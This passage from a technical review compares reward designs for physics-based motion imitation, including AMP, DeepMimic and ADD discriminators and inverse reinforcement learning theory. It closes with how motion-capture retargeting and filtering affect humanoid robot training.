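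AMP did worst on the front flip, where the character shuffled forwards to avoid falling instead of flipping. A tracker can end an episode when the pose strays too far from the target, but AMP can't do this because it has no current target to compare the pose with.

### Learning only how the errors combine

The *Adversarial Differential Discriminator* (ADD) keeps the timetable and learns the rest. Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators*. At each step, the program subtracts the agent's features from those of the current target, much as in *DeepMimic*. This gives a long list of errors, Δ, for the joints, their speeds and the position of the body. No designer sets weights or kernels for them. Instead, the whole list goes to a discriminator, which learns to distinguish the agent's errors from a list of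 zeros. It maximises

log D(0) + E_agent[ log(1 − D(Δ)) ] − λ · E_agent[ ‖gradient of D at Δ‖² ]

and the reward has the same form as in GAIL:

r = −log(1 − D(Δ))

Suppose the agent's knees are usually 20° off and its other joints only 2°. The knee errors are the easiest to distinguish from zero, so the discriminator's score comes to depend mainly on them, and the agent gains most by correcting its knees. Once the knees are also only 2° off, the score shifts to depend on whichever errors are now easiest to distinguish. A weighted sum keeps the same weights throughout. A network can also respond to combinations of errors, such as a bent knee that matters only when the foot is on the ground.

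With ADD, the timetable and the formula turn out to be separate choices:

| | Designers write the comparison | A network learns it during training |
|---|---|---|
| Each target has a fixed time | *DeepMimic* | ADD |
| Targets have no fixed time | Optimal transport | AMP |

The discriminator's only example of good tracking is the list of zeros, so it could learn to output 1 for exactly zero error and 0 for everything else. Like a kernel with an enormous k, this would give the agent no indication of how to improve. The gradient penalty prevents this by limiting how steeply the score can fall.

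Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues tested where to apply the penalty. Without a penalty, agents often failed to learn. A different kind of penalty, applied between the agent's errors and zero, also led to much higher tracking errors. Applying the standard penalty only at zero, the counterpart of what AMP does, worked better, but not as well as applying it at the agent's errors. Applying it at both gave about the same final accuracy as applying it at the agent's errors alone, and agents learned slightly faster.

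### AMP, DeepMimic and ADD on the same motions

In October 2025, Peng published a comparison of the three methods on eleven motions as part of MimicKit. The comparison used five policies for each method and motion, differing only in their random starting values. An episode ended early if the character touched the ground where it shouldn't, but not if its pose strayed from the target. The table gives the average position error in metres for seven of the motions, with the standard deviation across the five policies.

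| Motion | AMP | DeepMimic | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.132 ± 0.021 | 0.009 ± 0.001 | 0.009 ± 0.001 |
| Run | 0.163 ± 0.008 | 0.013 ± 0.002 | 0.165 ± 0.017 |
| Spin kick | 0.064 ± 0.010 | 0.078 ± 0.062 | 0.025 ± 0.000 |
| Cartwheel | 0.076 ± 0.006 | 0.144 ± 0.153 | 0.017 ± 0.000 |
| Backflip | 0.267 ± 0.015 | 0.111 ± 0.054 | 0.062 ± 0.001 |
| Roll | 0.141 ± 0.031 | 0.115 ± 0.132 | 0.152 ± 0.005 |
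| Sideflip | 0.387 ± 0.011 | 0.138 ± 0.004 | 0.145 ± 0.006 |

The ADD paper reports the same figures, so both sets come from one experiment. The measure also compares each pose with a timed target and includes the character's position in the room, and AMP is not designed to match either.

On the cartwheel, *DeepMimic*'s average error was more than eight times ADD's, but its spread was larger than its average. Errors can't be negative, so its policies must have differed greatly. For example, three policies with an error of 0.02 m and two with 0.33 m would give almost exactly these figures. This fits what Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues report, that about half of the *DeepMimic* runs got stuck in poor behaviour on the cartwheel and the backflip. ADD's advantage on the cartwheel was therefore mostly that it never got stuck. How the two compare when both succeed is much less clear from these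 averages.

Peng notes that ending episodes when the pose strays generally makes trackers much more accurate and consistent. This is the usual safeguard against getting stuck, and both *DeepMimic* and ADD normally use it. The comparison was run without it, and shows that learned weighting can make up for its absence on some motions. It doesn't show how much of the advantage would remain with the safeguard in place.

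Learned weighting does not always prevent such failures either. On the roll, ADD characters lay down and got up again without rolling, and on the sideflip they stayed standing. The small spread on these motions means ADD failed consistently. *DeepMimic* must have done much better in some attempts at the roll.

ADD has a different weakness in running. It matched joint speeds better than *DeepMimic* did, but its position error was almost thirteen times as large. This measure averages the errors of the joints relative to the pelvis with the error of the pelvis itself. With a dozen joints, a runner whose limbs matched perfectly but who was about two metres from the right place would have a position error of 0.165. Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues attribute the result to poor tracking of the body's position. They suspect that this position gets too little emphasis because it makes up only three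 of the discriminator's many inputs, and the gradient penalty stops the discriminator from reacting strongly to so few.

*DeepMimic* and ADD each had the lower position error on five of the eleven motions and tied on the walk, though the differences were often tiny. ADD had the lower joint-speed error on nine. Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues also trained single policies on larger collections of motions, one about an hour and a half long. Position errors were again nearly equal, and ADD moved more smoothly. ADD's clearest advantage was on a parkour vault over boxes, where it had an error of 3 cm and the *DeepMimic* character tripped and ran on the spot.

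The practical case for ADD rests more on saved effort. Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues had to retune the *DeepMimic* reward carefully when they moved from the humanoid to a simulated robot. Even compared with the retuned reward, ADD was more accurate on the robot's kick and punch, though not on its walk.

### A body with 700 muscles

Setting weights by hand gets harder as the body gets more complicated. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (Wei, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses the ADD reward for a simulated human body driven by 700 muscles. The policy sets the signal to every muscle fifty times a second. During walking, the body's joint angles were at most 2° off on average. Across harder skills such as cartwheels and backflips, they were at most 7° off, and body parts were about 6 cm from their targets.

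This shows that the learned reward works at such a scale, but not that a hand-set reward would fail. The paper mainly compares exploration methods. With the same environment and reward, a method that steered exploration towards promising muscle signals learned to run accurately, while ordinary PPO's errors stayed much higher.

Wei, Zuo and colleagues also found that accurate tracking left muscle activity largely undetermined. When they rewarded only tracking, the simulated muscle signals during walking had an average correlation of 0.48 with those measured in a real person. Adding a reward for matching the measured signals raised the correlation to 0.97 and hardly changed the visible movement.

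### A discriminator that becomes too good

Early in training, an agent moves so badly that the discriminator soon learns to distinguish almost all of its behaviour from the expert's. Suppose a GAIL discriminator gives a clumsy step a score of 0.001 and a slightly better one 0.002. The rewards differ by only 0.001, which is too little to guide the agent towards the better step. This is called *discriminator saturation*, and it has the same effect as being on the flat part of a narrow kernel.

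Peng, Ma and colleagues chose squared errors for AMP because GAIL's loss is prone to this problem. The AMP reward rises fastest near a score of −1, so small differences between bad movements still affect the reward. But if every movement scores −1, every reward is zero. Li and colleagues describe other methods that use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are and can therefore shrink as they get closer, even before they overlap.

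Flaws in the recordings can make saturation permanent. After retargeting, a foot may slide along the floor or sink into it, which a simulated robot can't reproduce. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *PDM* that a discriminator can use these flaws to identify the recordings, however well the robot moves.

Parallel-Policy Distribution Matching trains two policies at once. One learns to follow the recording through an ordinary tracking reward. The other learns the task, such as climbing onto a box, and gets an additional reward from a discriminator that compares its motion with the first policy's. The discriminator never receives the recording itself. Both motions come from the simulator, so it can't use physically impossible foot movements to tell them apart.

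In simulation, Zhang, Luo and colleagues trained it to copy 12 clips and measured the gap between the discriminator's average scores for its two sources. The gap was smaller than with AMP on all 12 clips, but the tracking error was smaller on only 7. Making the two sources harder to tell apart evidently doesn't guarantee a more accurate copy, though each gap comes from a different discriminator, so the comparison is rough.

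A test with random noise supports the same conclusion. Zhang, Luo and colleagues added different amounts of noise to the actions of a trained tracking policy. Without noise, the discriminator relied heavily on a few features and easily separated the tracking policy from the task policy. At a noise level of 0.05, equal to that of the task policy, it could barely separate them. However, the task policy tracked most accurately when the tracking policy's noise level was 0.03, and at 0.1 the tracking policy always failed.

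The benefits were clearer on tasks that go beyond the recording. A real humanoid robot climbed onto a 56 cm box after training with a recorded climb onto a 40 cm one. AMP failed to learn the climb in simulation with the same simple task reward. But this approach requires training a second policy, which makes each round of training 1.5 to 2 times as long.

### A few behaviours out of many

An agent can also earn a good reward through *mode collapse*, repeating a few movements that the discriminator rates highly and ignoring the rest of the recordings. A perfect discriminator would rate a movement lower if the agent overused it, as the AMP arithmetic above shows. But Li and colleagues explain that a real one may still rate an overused movement highly because it closely resembles one recorded example.

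Peng, Ma and colleagues list this as a limitation of AMP, and newer methods still have the problem. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that their flipping robot sometimes drifted towards just moving forwards, and often left out key moments of the recorded flip.

One remedy is to give both the policy and the discriminator a label for the kind of movement, so that the agent can't satisfy the discriminator by walking when the label is for jumping. It can still learn only one kind of walk, however. Other methods give the policy a numerical code and reward it for behaviour from which a network can recover the code, so different codes must produce different movements. A tracking reward doesn't have this problem in the same form, because each clip supplies its own targets and skipping a clip lowers the reward.

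### A reward that keeps changing

A fixed kernel always gives the same reward for the same error, but a discriminator changes throughout training, so a movement that earned 0.8 may later earn 0.5. The network that estimates the expected return has to adjust to these changes, and large swings in the discriminator can undo what the policy has learned. In AMP, the gradient penalty was the most important safeguard. Without it, performance fluctuated widely and the finished movements had visible flaws. Peng, Ma and colleagues also train the discriminator on the agent's older movements to keep it from overfitting to the latest batch.

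A shifting scale also makes the reward a poor record of progress. Zhang, Luo and colleagues demonstrated this by gradually replacing the tracking policy's own reward with a reward for resembling the task policy. The discriminator-based reward stayed at about 0.69 throughout, which is its value when the discriminator can't distinguish between two sources. It was still 0.69 when no tracking reward was left and both policies failed completely, because they failed in the same way. To find out whether an agent has improved, researchers need a separate measure that stays fixed, such as the distance from the recorded joint positions.

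### Which method to use, and what remains to choose

Li and colleagues recommend choosing between hand-written and learned rewards according to the designer's priorities. Hand-written, time-aligned rewards suit tasks where the agent must copy a given motion accurately, and designers can see which term causes a problem. AMP-style discriminators suit large, unlabelled collections of clips and tasks where the agent must depart from those clips, but they are harder to train and offer less control over details.

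They reject several broader claims made for either side. Trackers can also handle large collections of motions if the policy receives a good representation of each one. Success on real robots depends mainly on other measures, such as varying the physics during training.

With a learned comparison, designers still choose which features the discriminator receives. When Peng, Ma and colleagues left joint speeds out of those features in AMP, a character held a fixed pose on the ground instead of rolling.

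The scale of each feature also acts as an implicit weight. If a discriminator receives foot positions in centimetres instead of metres, the numbers are a hundred times larger, so a gradient penalty of the same strength lets the score change far more for the same physical error. Zhang, Luo and colleagues avoid this by dividing each input by its typical variation during training. The units then no longer matter, but a feature that normally varies little gains influence, even if it is unimportant to the movement.

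## How does tracking an expert differ from inferring what the expert wanted?

A discriminator and a hand-written kernel both score how closely the agent resembles the expert, without representing why the expert acted that way. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same kind of recording but searches for a reward that would have made the expert's behaviour a good choice.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons for inferring a reward function from demonstrations. One is to build a better imitator, in which case a wrong reward is acceptable if it produces the right behaviour. The other is to learn what a person prefers, which is much harder because the reward itself has to be right.

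### A walk round a puddle

In one example, an expert stands on a floor of square tiles at (0, 0). The door is at (4, 0), and a puddle covers the tile at (2, 0) between them. The expert moves one tile at a time through (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1) and (3, 0), and reaches the door on the sixth step.

A tracking reward for this walk could be exp(−d²) per step, where d is the distance in tiles between the agent and the expert at that moment. A perfect copy scores 6. A goal reward could instead subtract 1 for every step until the agent reaches the door and 10 for stepping into the puddle. The recorded walk then scores −6, while the straight line, which takes four steps including one into the puddle, scores −14.

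Both rewards make the recorded walk optimal. They disagree once something in the room changes:

| Change | Best walk under the tracking reward | Best walk under the goal reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | The recorded walk | The recorded walk or another dry route of six steps |
| The puddle dries up | The recorded walk | Straight to the door in four steps |
| The puddle moves to (2, 1) | The recorded walk, now through the puddle | Straight to the door in four steps |
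| The door moves to (4, 2) | The recorded walk, which now ends at a wall | A dry route of six steps to the new door |

In the third row, an agent that walks straight to the door and waits there stays dry but earns only 2.8 of the 6 tracking points. The tracking reward has no term for water or doors, so moving them does not change the reward.

### From behaviour to a reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards fit a given policy. Suppose the reward R depends only on the state. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the expert acts, and P_a the same table for another action a. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every a and in every state,

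(P₁ − P_a) · (I − γ·P₁)⁻¹ · R ≥ 0

where I is the identity matrix. The part (I − γ·P₁)⁻¹·R gives the long-run value of each state if the expert carries on as before. The inequality therefore means that no other single step would lead, on average, to better places.

A reward of zero everywhere always makes the expert's policy optimal, because every behaviour is then equally good. Ng and Russell therefore look for the reward under which the expert's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. But the tracking reward also makes the expert's policy optimal, as long as the state includes the time. The recorded walk alone is therefore as consistent with "be where the expert was" as with "reach the door and stay dry".

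Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, narrow the search by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). For the walk, the features could be the number of steps and the number of wet tiles. The expected return of a policy π is then w · μ(π), where

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γ·φ(s₁) + γ²·φ(s₂) + … ]

is the policy's expected total of each feature. If the agent's totals differ from the expert's by at most ε altogether, and no weight is larger than 1, their returns differ by at most ε. This holds whatever the weights are, so the agent can do about as well as the expert without anyone knowing them.

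Suppose the expert makes the trip twenty times, taking the detour nineteen times and wading straight through once. Without discounting, the averages are 5.9 steps and 0.05 wet tiles per trip. An agent with the same averages counts as a perfect match for the expert, even if its detours always pass the puddle on the other side. A tracking reward would penalise that agent at three of the six steps of each detour.

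Abbeel and Ng find such an agent by looking for reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. They train a new policy on those weights and repeat until the margin is small. Each round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. The procedure may never recover the expert's true reward, but the agent does nearly as well as the expert under that reward.

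Many policies can have the same feature averages. Ziebart and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one that matches the averages and is otherwise as random as possible. If actions have predictable outcomes, the probability of a path is

P(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z

where f(path) contains the path's feature totals and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This model expects good paths to be common and poor ones to be rare, so an occasional mistake does not contradict it. To fit the weights, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts them by a small multiple of the expert's average features minus the model's. Ziebart and colleagues used it to learn the route preferences of Pittsburgh taxi drivers from over 100,000 miles of GPS data.

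We can estimate the penalty for a wet tile from how often the expert made a mistake in the twenty trips. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from a route's score, a wet tile subtracts an unknown amount p, and the detour and the straight line are the only routes. The detour scores −6 and the straight line −4 − p, so the odds in favour of the detour are exp(p − 2). The expert waded once in twenty trips, which makes the odds 19 to 1 and p = 2 + ln 19, or about 4.9. If the expert had waded once in a hundred trips, p would be about 6.6.

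With one recorded detour and no mistakes, a larger p always fits better, so the best estimate is infinite. The walk shows only that the expert prefers taking two extra steps to getting wet. A designer with a single recording has to limit the weights or use other knowledge to get a sensible answer.

### Recovering the weights of a tracking cost

Control engineers study a closely related problem called *inverse optimal control*, in which they know how a controller acts and look for the cost that it minimises. Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse optimal output tracking for continuous-time linear systems*, apply it to a controller that already tracks a reference. They assume that it minimises

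cost = ½ ∫ [ (y − y_d)ᵀ Q (y − y_d) + uᵀ R u ] · e^(−ρt) dt

In this formula, y is the system's output, y_d is the reference, u is the control input and ρ is a discount rate. The matrix Q weights tracking errors, and R weights control effort.

Their algorithm starts from a guess for Q and computes the best controller for it. It compares this controller with the known one, adjusts a matrix of long-run costs to reduce the difference, and works back from that matrix to a new Q. R must be known in advance because doubling both Q and R doubles every cost and leaves the best controller unchanged.

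Even with R known, Q may not be unique. Part of the matrix of long-run costs keeps its starting value throughout the updates, so the recovered Q can depend on the first guess. Mo and colleagues' method also requires exact linear equations for the system and at least as many outputs as states, which rules out most walking robots. Because the reference is given, the cost reveals only how the controller trades accuracy against effort, not why anyone would want to follow that reference.

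### Why many rewards fit the same walk

A designer can change a reward in several ways without changing the best behaviour. The simplest is to multiply it by a positive number. Adding a constant also changes nothing if every episode has the same length, but it can change the best behaviour if the agent can end the episode. Adding 2 to every step of the walk would make each dry step worth +1, so the agent would do better to keep wandering than to reach the door. Smyrnakis and colleagues used the same effect when they added 8 to their squared-error reward so that the agent would not gain by falling early.

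*Potential shaping* is less obvious. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

new reward = old reward + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ be minus the number of steps to the door, ignoring the puddle, with no discounting. Each step towards the door now earns an extra 1, and each step away loses 1. Φ rises from −4 at the start to 0 at the door, so every route to the door gains 4. The detour now scores −2 and the straight line −10, so the gap is still 8. The new reward seems to describe somebody who enjoys getting closer to the door, but it produces the same behaviour as the old one.

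The third kind of change affects actions with uncertain results. Suppose a tile beside the puddle is slippery, and anyone who steps on it slides into the water one time in ten. A penalty of 10 for landing in the water then averages 1 per step on the tile. A penalty of 1 for stepping on the tile, whether or not they slip, has the same average, so an expert with either reward behaves identically. If the tile freezes and people slip half the time, the first penalty averages 5 and the second is still 1. Only an expert with the first reward would now take two extra steps to avoid the tile.

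Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all possible policies in the same order exactly when some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and this redistribution turns one into the other. If the expert makes random mistakes of the kind the algorithm assumes, unlimited data can narrow the reward down to a group whose members all rank policies the same way. The remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent uses the reward in the environment where the expert was observed. Data from a perfect expert narrow the reward down less, because the expert would take the same path whether the penalty for a puddle were 3 or 3,000.

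Neither kind of expert provides a guarantee for a new environment, as the frozen tile example shows. This is a serious limit for robots, because changing the body also changes what actions do. A reward that fits a person's walk may not produce the same priorities in a machine with different legs.

More varied observations reduce the ambiguity about what the expert wanted. Skalse and Abate describe earlier work by Cao and colleagues, who did this by combining observations from several environments. In the puddle example, if one more recording shows the expert walking straight to the door after the puddle has dried up, the original tracking reward no longer fits the behaviour.

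### Goals and errors of planning

All these methods assume that the expert is good at getting what they want, at least on average. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what can be inferred without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. In the simplest proof, the planner ignores the reward and always produces the same behaviour.

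Several explanations therefore fit the walk to the door:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Reach the door and stay dry | Plans well |
| Avoid the door and get wet | Plans as badly as possible |
| Zero for everything | Always walks this way, whatever the reward |
| 1 for each action the expert takes, 0 for any other | Takes the best next action without looking ahead |

Watching the expert in more environments does not rule out any of the explanations, because each can be extended to fit whatever the expert does there. The explanation in the last row is close to an imitation reward. It fits the evidence perfectly, but it contains no purpose beyond doing what the expert did.

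Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy, does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains the behaviour generates it when the planner is run on the reward, so describing the behaviour takes hardly more code than describing the pair. A few more lines turn the behaviour into one of the last two rows of the table, so those rows are about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing both the reward and the planner also takes very little code, so a sensible explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

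Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the empty ones, since it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. A critic could object that the shortest program for a person's behaviour may contain the person's goals, and that an observer could look for them there. Armstrong and Mindermann counter that judgements about what counts as irrational vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of questions, so the behaviour alone cannot settle them. Even if their conjecture is false, simplicity does not distinguish a goal from its opposite.

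People infer each other's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they did not learn from observation alone. They suggest giving an algorithm a small set of such assumptions and letting it learn the rest from data.

Skalse and Abate recount other researchers' attempts at this, which had mixed results. Shah and colleagues learned a model of the person's planning and the person's reward in two separate steps, and had significant practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues built known human biases into the model. They found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrink as the model improves.

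For motion capture, the necessary assumption is often easy to accept, since a gymnast recorded turning a cartwheel presumably meant to turn one. It is much harder to assume that every detail served a purpose, because a bent elbow could be technique, habit or a slip.

### Which wrong assumptions still give a usable reward

No simple model describes people exactly, so an inference method has to tolerate some error in its model of the expert. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much error three common models tolerate. One assumes that the expert always acts optimally. A second, called *Boltzmann rationality*, assumes that the expert takes action a in state s with a probability proportional to

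exp(β · Q(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the best return available after that action and β sets how strongly the expert favours good actions. The third assumes that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, a version of the maximum entropy idea.

Skalse and Abate use two standards to judge an inferred reward. The weaker standard requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. For each standard, they ask what is guaranteed with unlimited data.

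| Model of the expert | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the expert takes the best action most often in every state and every other action sometimes | A wrong β |
| Reward plus randomness | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

Boltzmann rationality is the least strict of the three. An expert's mistakes can follow almost any pattern, provided the best action is the most frequent one in every state. A systematic mistake breaks this condition. If the expert usually takes a bad shortcut at one tile, the algorithm will infer that the shortcut is good.

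None of the models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong assumptions about what actions lead to. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 (both rank policies the same way) to 1. With any error in the discount factor or the model of the environment, however small, they could not guarantee a difference below 0.5, which is very large on this scale. In 2022, they had expected that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a nearly correct reward.

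Potential shaping explains the problem. Shaping that has no effect at a discount factor of 0.99 leaves an extra reward of (0.99 − 0.98)·Φ(s′) for entering state s′ when the discount factor is 0.98. If the puddle tile has a potential of 1,000, the extra reward is 10, which cancels the penalty for getting wet.

A small sampling error in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred preference, because an expert who barely prefers dry tiles acts almost identically to one who barely prefers wet tiles.

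These worst-case results show that the data do not rule out a badly wrong reward, but they do not measure how often an algorithm picks one. A method that prefers small, simple rewards is unlikely to give a tile a potential of 1,000 without evidence. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, but only if the true reward remains among them. They recommend examining learned rewards carefully before using them.

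### Fitting a purpose to a few keyframes

Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Sparse Demonstrations*, infer a cost from a handful of keyframes, each with a suggested time. A robot may be too weak to keep to those times, so they also learn a *time warp*, a function that converts the demonstrator's time into the robot's. They look for the cost and the time warp that minimise

Σ ‖ keyframe i − robot's output at the warped time of keyframe i ‖²

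The computer first finds the robot's best trajectory for the current cost and measures the tracking error, which is how far that trajectory passes from the keyframes. It then calculates how a small change in each parameter would move the trajectory, adjusts the parameters and repeats the process. The tracking error is used to choose the cost, and the robot then minimises that cost rather than the tracking error.

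They first tested this on a simulated arm with two joints. The cost had four unknown weights, one for each joint's distance from a known goal and one for each joint's speed. They fixed the weight on effort to set the scale. The time warp added a fifth unknown, a speed factor. Each keyframe supplies two joint angles, so five unknowns require at least three keyframes. But with one to three keyframes, the arm passed through them and the learned weights were still wrong, while the method recovered the true values with four or eight.

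They then gave the arm a new starting position and more time. The table shows how far it finished from the goal, in a combined measure of joint angles and speeds.

| What the method learned | Keyframes | Final distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Four weights, goal known | 1 | 0.0060 |
| Four weights, goal known | 2 | 0.0052 |
| Four weights, goal known | 3 | 0.0045 |
| Four weights, goal known | 4 | 0.0042 |
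| Four weights, goal known | 8 | 0.0039 |
| Neural network, goal unknown | 5, all early in the motion | 1.38 |
| Neural network, goal unknown | 5, one of them at the goal | 0.45 |
| Neural network, goal unknown | More than 5 | 0.24 |
| Curve through the keyframes | 8 | 21.6 |

The true cost gives an error of 0.0035. Even a single keyframe came close to that when the formula included the goal, because the designers had already supplied the most important part of the purpose. When a neural network also had to learn the goal, the error was at least forty times as large, and the choice of keyframes mattered a great deal.

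The last row is weak evidence against tracking because it comes from a fifth-order curve that the researchers extended far beyond the data, where such curves quickly become useless. A tracking reward would instead train a policy to return to the recorded motion.

In a second test, a simulated drone had to fly through two gates and land. Jin and colleagues placed five keyframes near the gates without checking whether the drone could reach them on time. Giving the keyframes random times in the right order raised the final loss only slightly, from 7.8 to 8.3, because the time warp adapted.

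Jin and colleagues also tried a cost based on the drone's squared distance from each of the four gateposts. A positive weight pushes the drone away from a post, and a negative one pulls it closer. All four learned weights were negative, so the drone flew through the gates because the posts attracted it from both sides. When they allowed only positive weights, the drone avoided the posts but failed to follow the keyframes, and the loss rose from 13 to 112.

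A person who demonstrates a flight between two posts presumably does not want the drone to approach the posts. The inferred cost reproduces the demonstrated path, but its formula would draw the drone towards a post that stood alone, which a person would expect it to avoid.

Jin and colleagues did test new starting positions and a new landing place. With a more flexible cost, the drone came within 1.0 to 1.7 units of the relevant keyframes on average, on a course about 16 units wide. But they didn't move the gates. The flexible cost depends only on the drone's position and effort, so if a gate were moved, the drone would still fly towards the gate's old position. The tracking reward in the puddle example fails in the same way.

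### One recording or a theory of the expert

Tracking an expert requires only one recording, and the designer doesn't have to decide whether the expert was rational, how far ahead the expert planned or which features of the world the expert cared about. Inferring a reward requires all these decisions and usually many more examples. Methods like Abbeel and Ng's also have to train a new policy every time the estimated reward changes, while a tracking reward is ready before training starts.

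The two approaches also fail differently. If the door moves, a tracker will predictably walk to where it used to be. An agent using an inferred reward can adapt to the door's new location, but an error in that reward may appear only after something changes, as with a drone whose inferred reward favors gateposts.

A tracking reward leaves out the purpose of a movement, which matters little for a dance or a cartwheel, where the movement itself is what the designer wants, but a great deal for picking up a cup that may stand anywhere on a table. Designers who know the purpose can often write it down and add it to the tracking reward, as Peng and colleagues did when they rewarded a character both for imitating a baseball pitch and for hitting the target.

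The case for inferring the expert's purpose is strongest when circumstances vary and nobody can write that purpose down. Abbeel and Ng give driving as an example. Drivers constantly weigh several aims against each other but would find it hard to state the exact weights, and a recording of one trip contains little information about the traffic on the next.

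## What if the demonstration cannot or should not be copied?

Using a tracking reward assumes that every recorded frame shows a pose worth reaching. This assumption fails if the agent's body can't reach the pose or if the recording is wrong. It also fails if a faithful copy doesn't achieve the movement's purpose, as when an agent reproduces a baseball pitch perfectly but the ball misses its target. Designers can repair an impossible or faulty recording before training starts. The recording of the pitch has no fault to repair, so they have to reward something besides imitation.

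### Fitting a recording to another body

People and humanoid robots differ in bone length, joint range, weight distribution and strength. The simplest way to retarget a motion is to copy the joint angles. Peng and colleagues did this for a simulated Atlas, a humanoid robot that weighs 170 kg, nearly four times as much as their usual character. The copied poses suited Atlas well enough to train new policies, which scored 0.99 for walking, 0.85 for running and 0.63 for a backflip, compared with 0.99, 0.95 and 0.73 for the usual character. The usual character's policies transferred poorly, scoring only about 0.01 for running and the backflip when run on Atlas without retraining.

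Copying joint angles causes problems when the limbs have different lengths. Suppose a person with 90 cm legs takes 70 cm steps. A robot with 70 cm legs that copies the person's joint angles takes 54 cm steps. If its pelvis still advances 70 cm per step, the foot on the ground has to slide 16 cm. If its pelvis stays at the person's height, its feet hang 20 cm above the floor.

Most retargeting programs therefore scale the motion first. They then use *inverse kinematics*, a search for joint angles that put the hands, feet and other body parts where they should be. Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025), in *Retargeting Matters*, present a program called GMR that computes the target position of body part b as

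target_b = s_b · (position_b − pelvis position) + s_root · pelvis position

The scale s_b can differ between body parts, which helps if a robot has short legs but long arms. The pelvis path uses the same scale in every direction, which Araújo and colleagues found crucial for preventing sliding feet. The program then searches for joint angles within the robot's limits, one frame at a time.

All of this is geometry. A pose can respect every joint limit and still require more torque than the motors can produce.

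### What retargeting errors do to training

To measure the effect of such errors, Araújo and colleagues prepared four versions of 21 motions for the G1, a humanoid robot made by Unitree. One version came from GMR, one from each of the open-source programs PHC and ProtoMotions, and one from Unitree. They trained a separate policy on each version, using the *BeyondMimic* reward without adjusting it.

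All four versions led to success rates above 98% on 14 of the motions. On the other motions, the worst results came from versions with visible faults. The table gives success rates in a second simulator, which the researchers set up to resemble real use.

| Motion and program | Fault in the reference | Success | Success with the other three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long dances, PHC | Robot sinks into the floor, by 60 cm in one case | 0% | 100% |
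| Stop-and-go run, ProtoMotions | Legs pass through each other | 26% | 74 to 100% |
| Another dance, GMR | Waist angle jumps suddenly | 51% | 100% |

The failed dances were about two minutes long, but the PHC version of another two-minute dance succeeded 99% of the time, so length was not the problem. An attempt also counts as a failure if the torso strays too far from its target height, so a robot that danced perfectly on top of the floor would probably have failed too. The 0% therefore partly reflects a target that no robot could meet.

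Height errors are hard to correct with a single shift. If one frame puts a foot 30 cm under the floor and the rest of the clip is right, raising the whole clip to fix that frame leaves the robot floating 30 cm above the floor in all the other frames. PHC's height correction left some motions floating by 30 cm or more, and Araújo and colleagues had to replace it.

Even with a good recording, the robot may fall immediately if it can't safely reach the first frame from the standard standing pose it starts in. With Unitree's version of one turning motion, the robot succeeded in 47% of attempts when it started at the first frame and in every attempt when it started 49 frames later.

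### Discarding bad clips and correcting the rest

Recordings made from ordinary video have more faults, because programs that estimate poses from video often misjudge the body's position relative to the floor. In *PHUMA*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) started from Humanoid-X, which has 231 hours of motion drawn largely from internet videos. They estimated the floor height in each recording by a majority vote over the heights of the feet, so that a few bad frames could not shift it. Then they cut the recordings into four-second clips and discarded clips that were jerky, had too little contact between feet and floor, or put the body's centre of mass far outside the area under its feet. The balance check catches people sitting on chairs, because the recording leaves out the chair that supported them.

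To isolate the effect of filtering, Lee and colleagues retargeted all the data in the same way and trained a policy on each selection:

| Training data | Hours | Success on held-out motions | Success on new videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 231 | 51% | 39% |
| One filter at a time | 110 to 141 | 81 to 83% | 74 to 78% |
| All filters | 62 | 87% | 80% |

The policy did far better with about a quarter of the data. The held-out motions had passed the same filters, which favours the filtered training sets, but the gain was at least as large on 504 videos the researchers recorded themselves. But strict filtering may also remove useful examples. On vertical movements in the new videos, the policy trained with all filters succeeded slightly less often than one trained with only the jerkiness filter (60% versus 63%).

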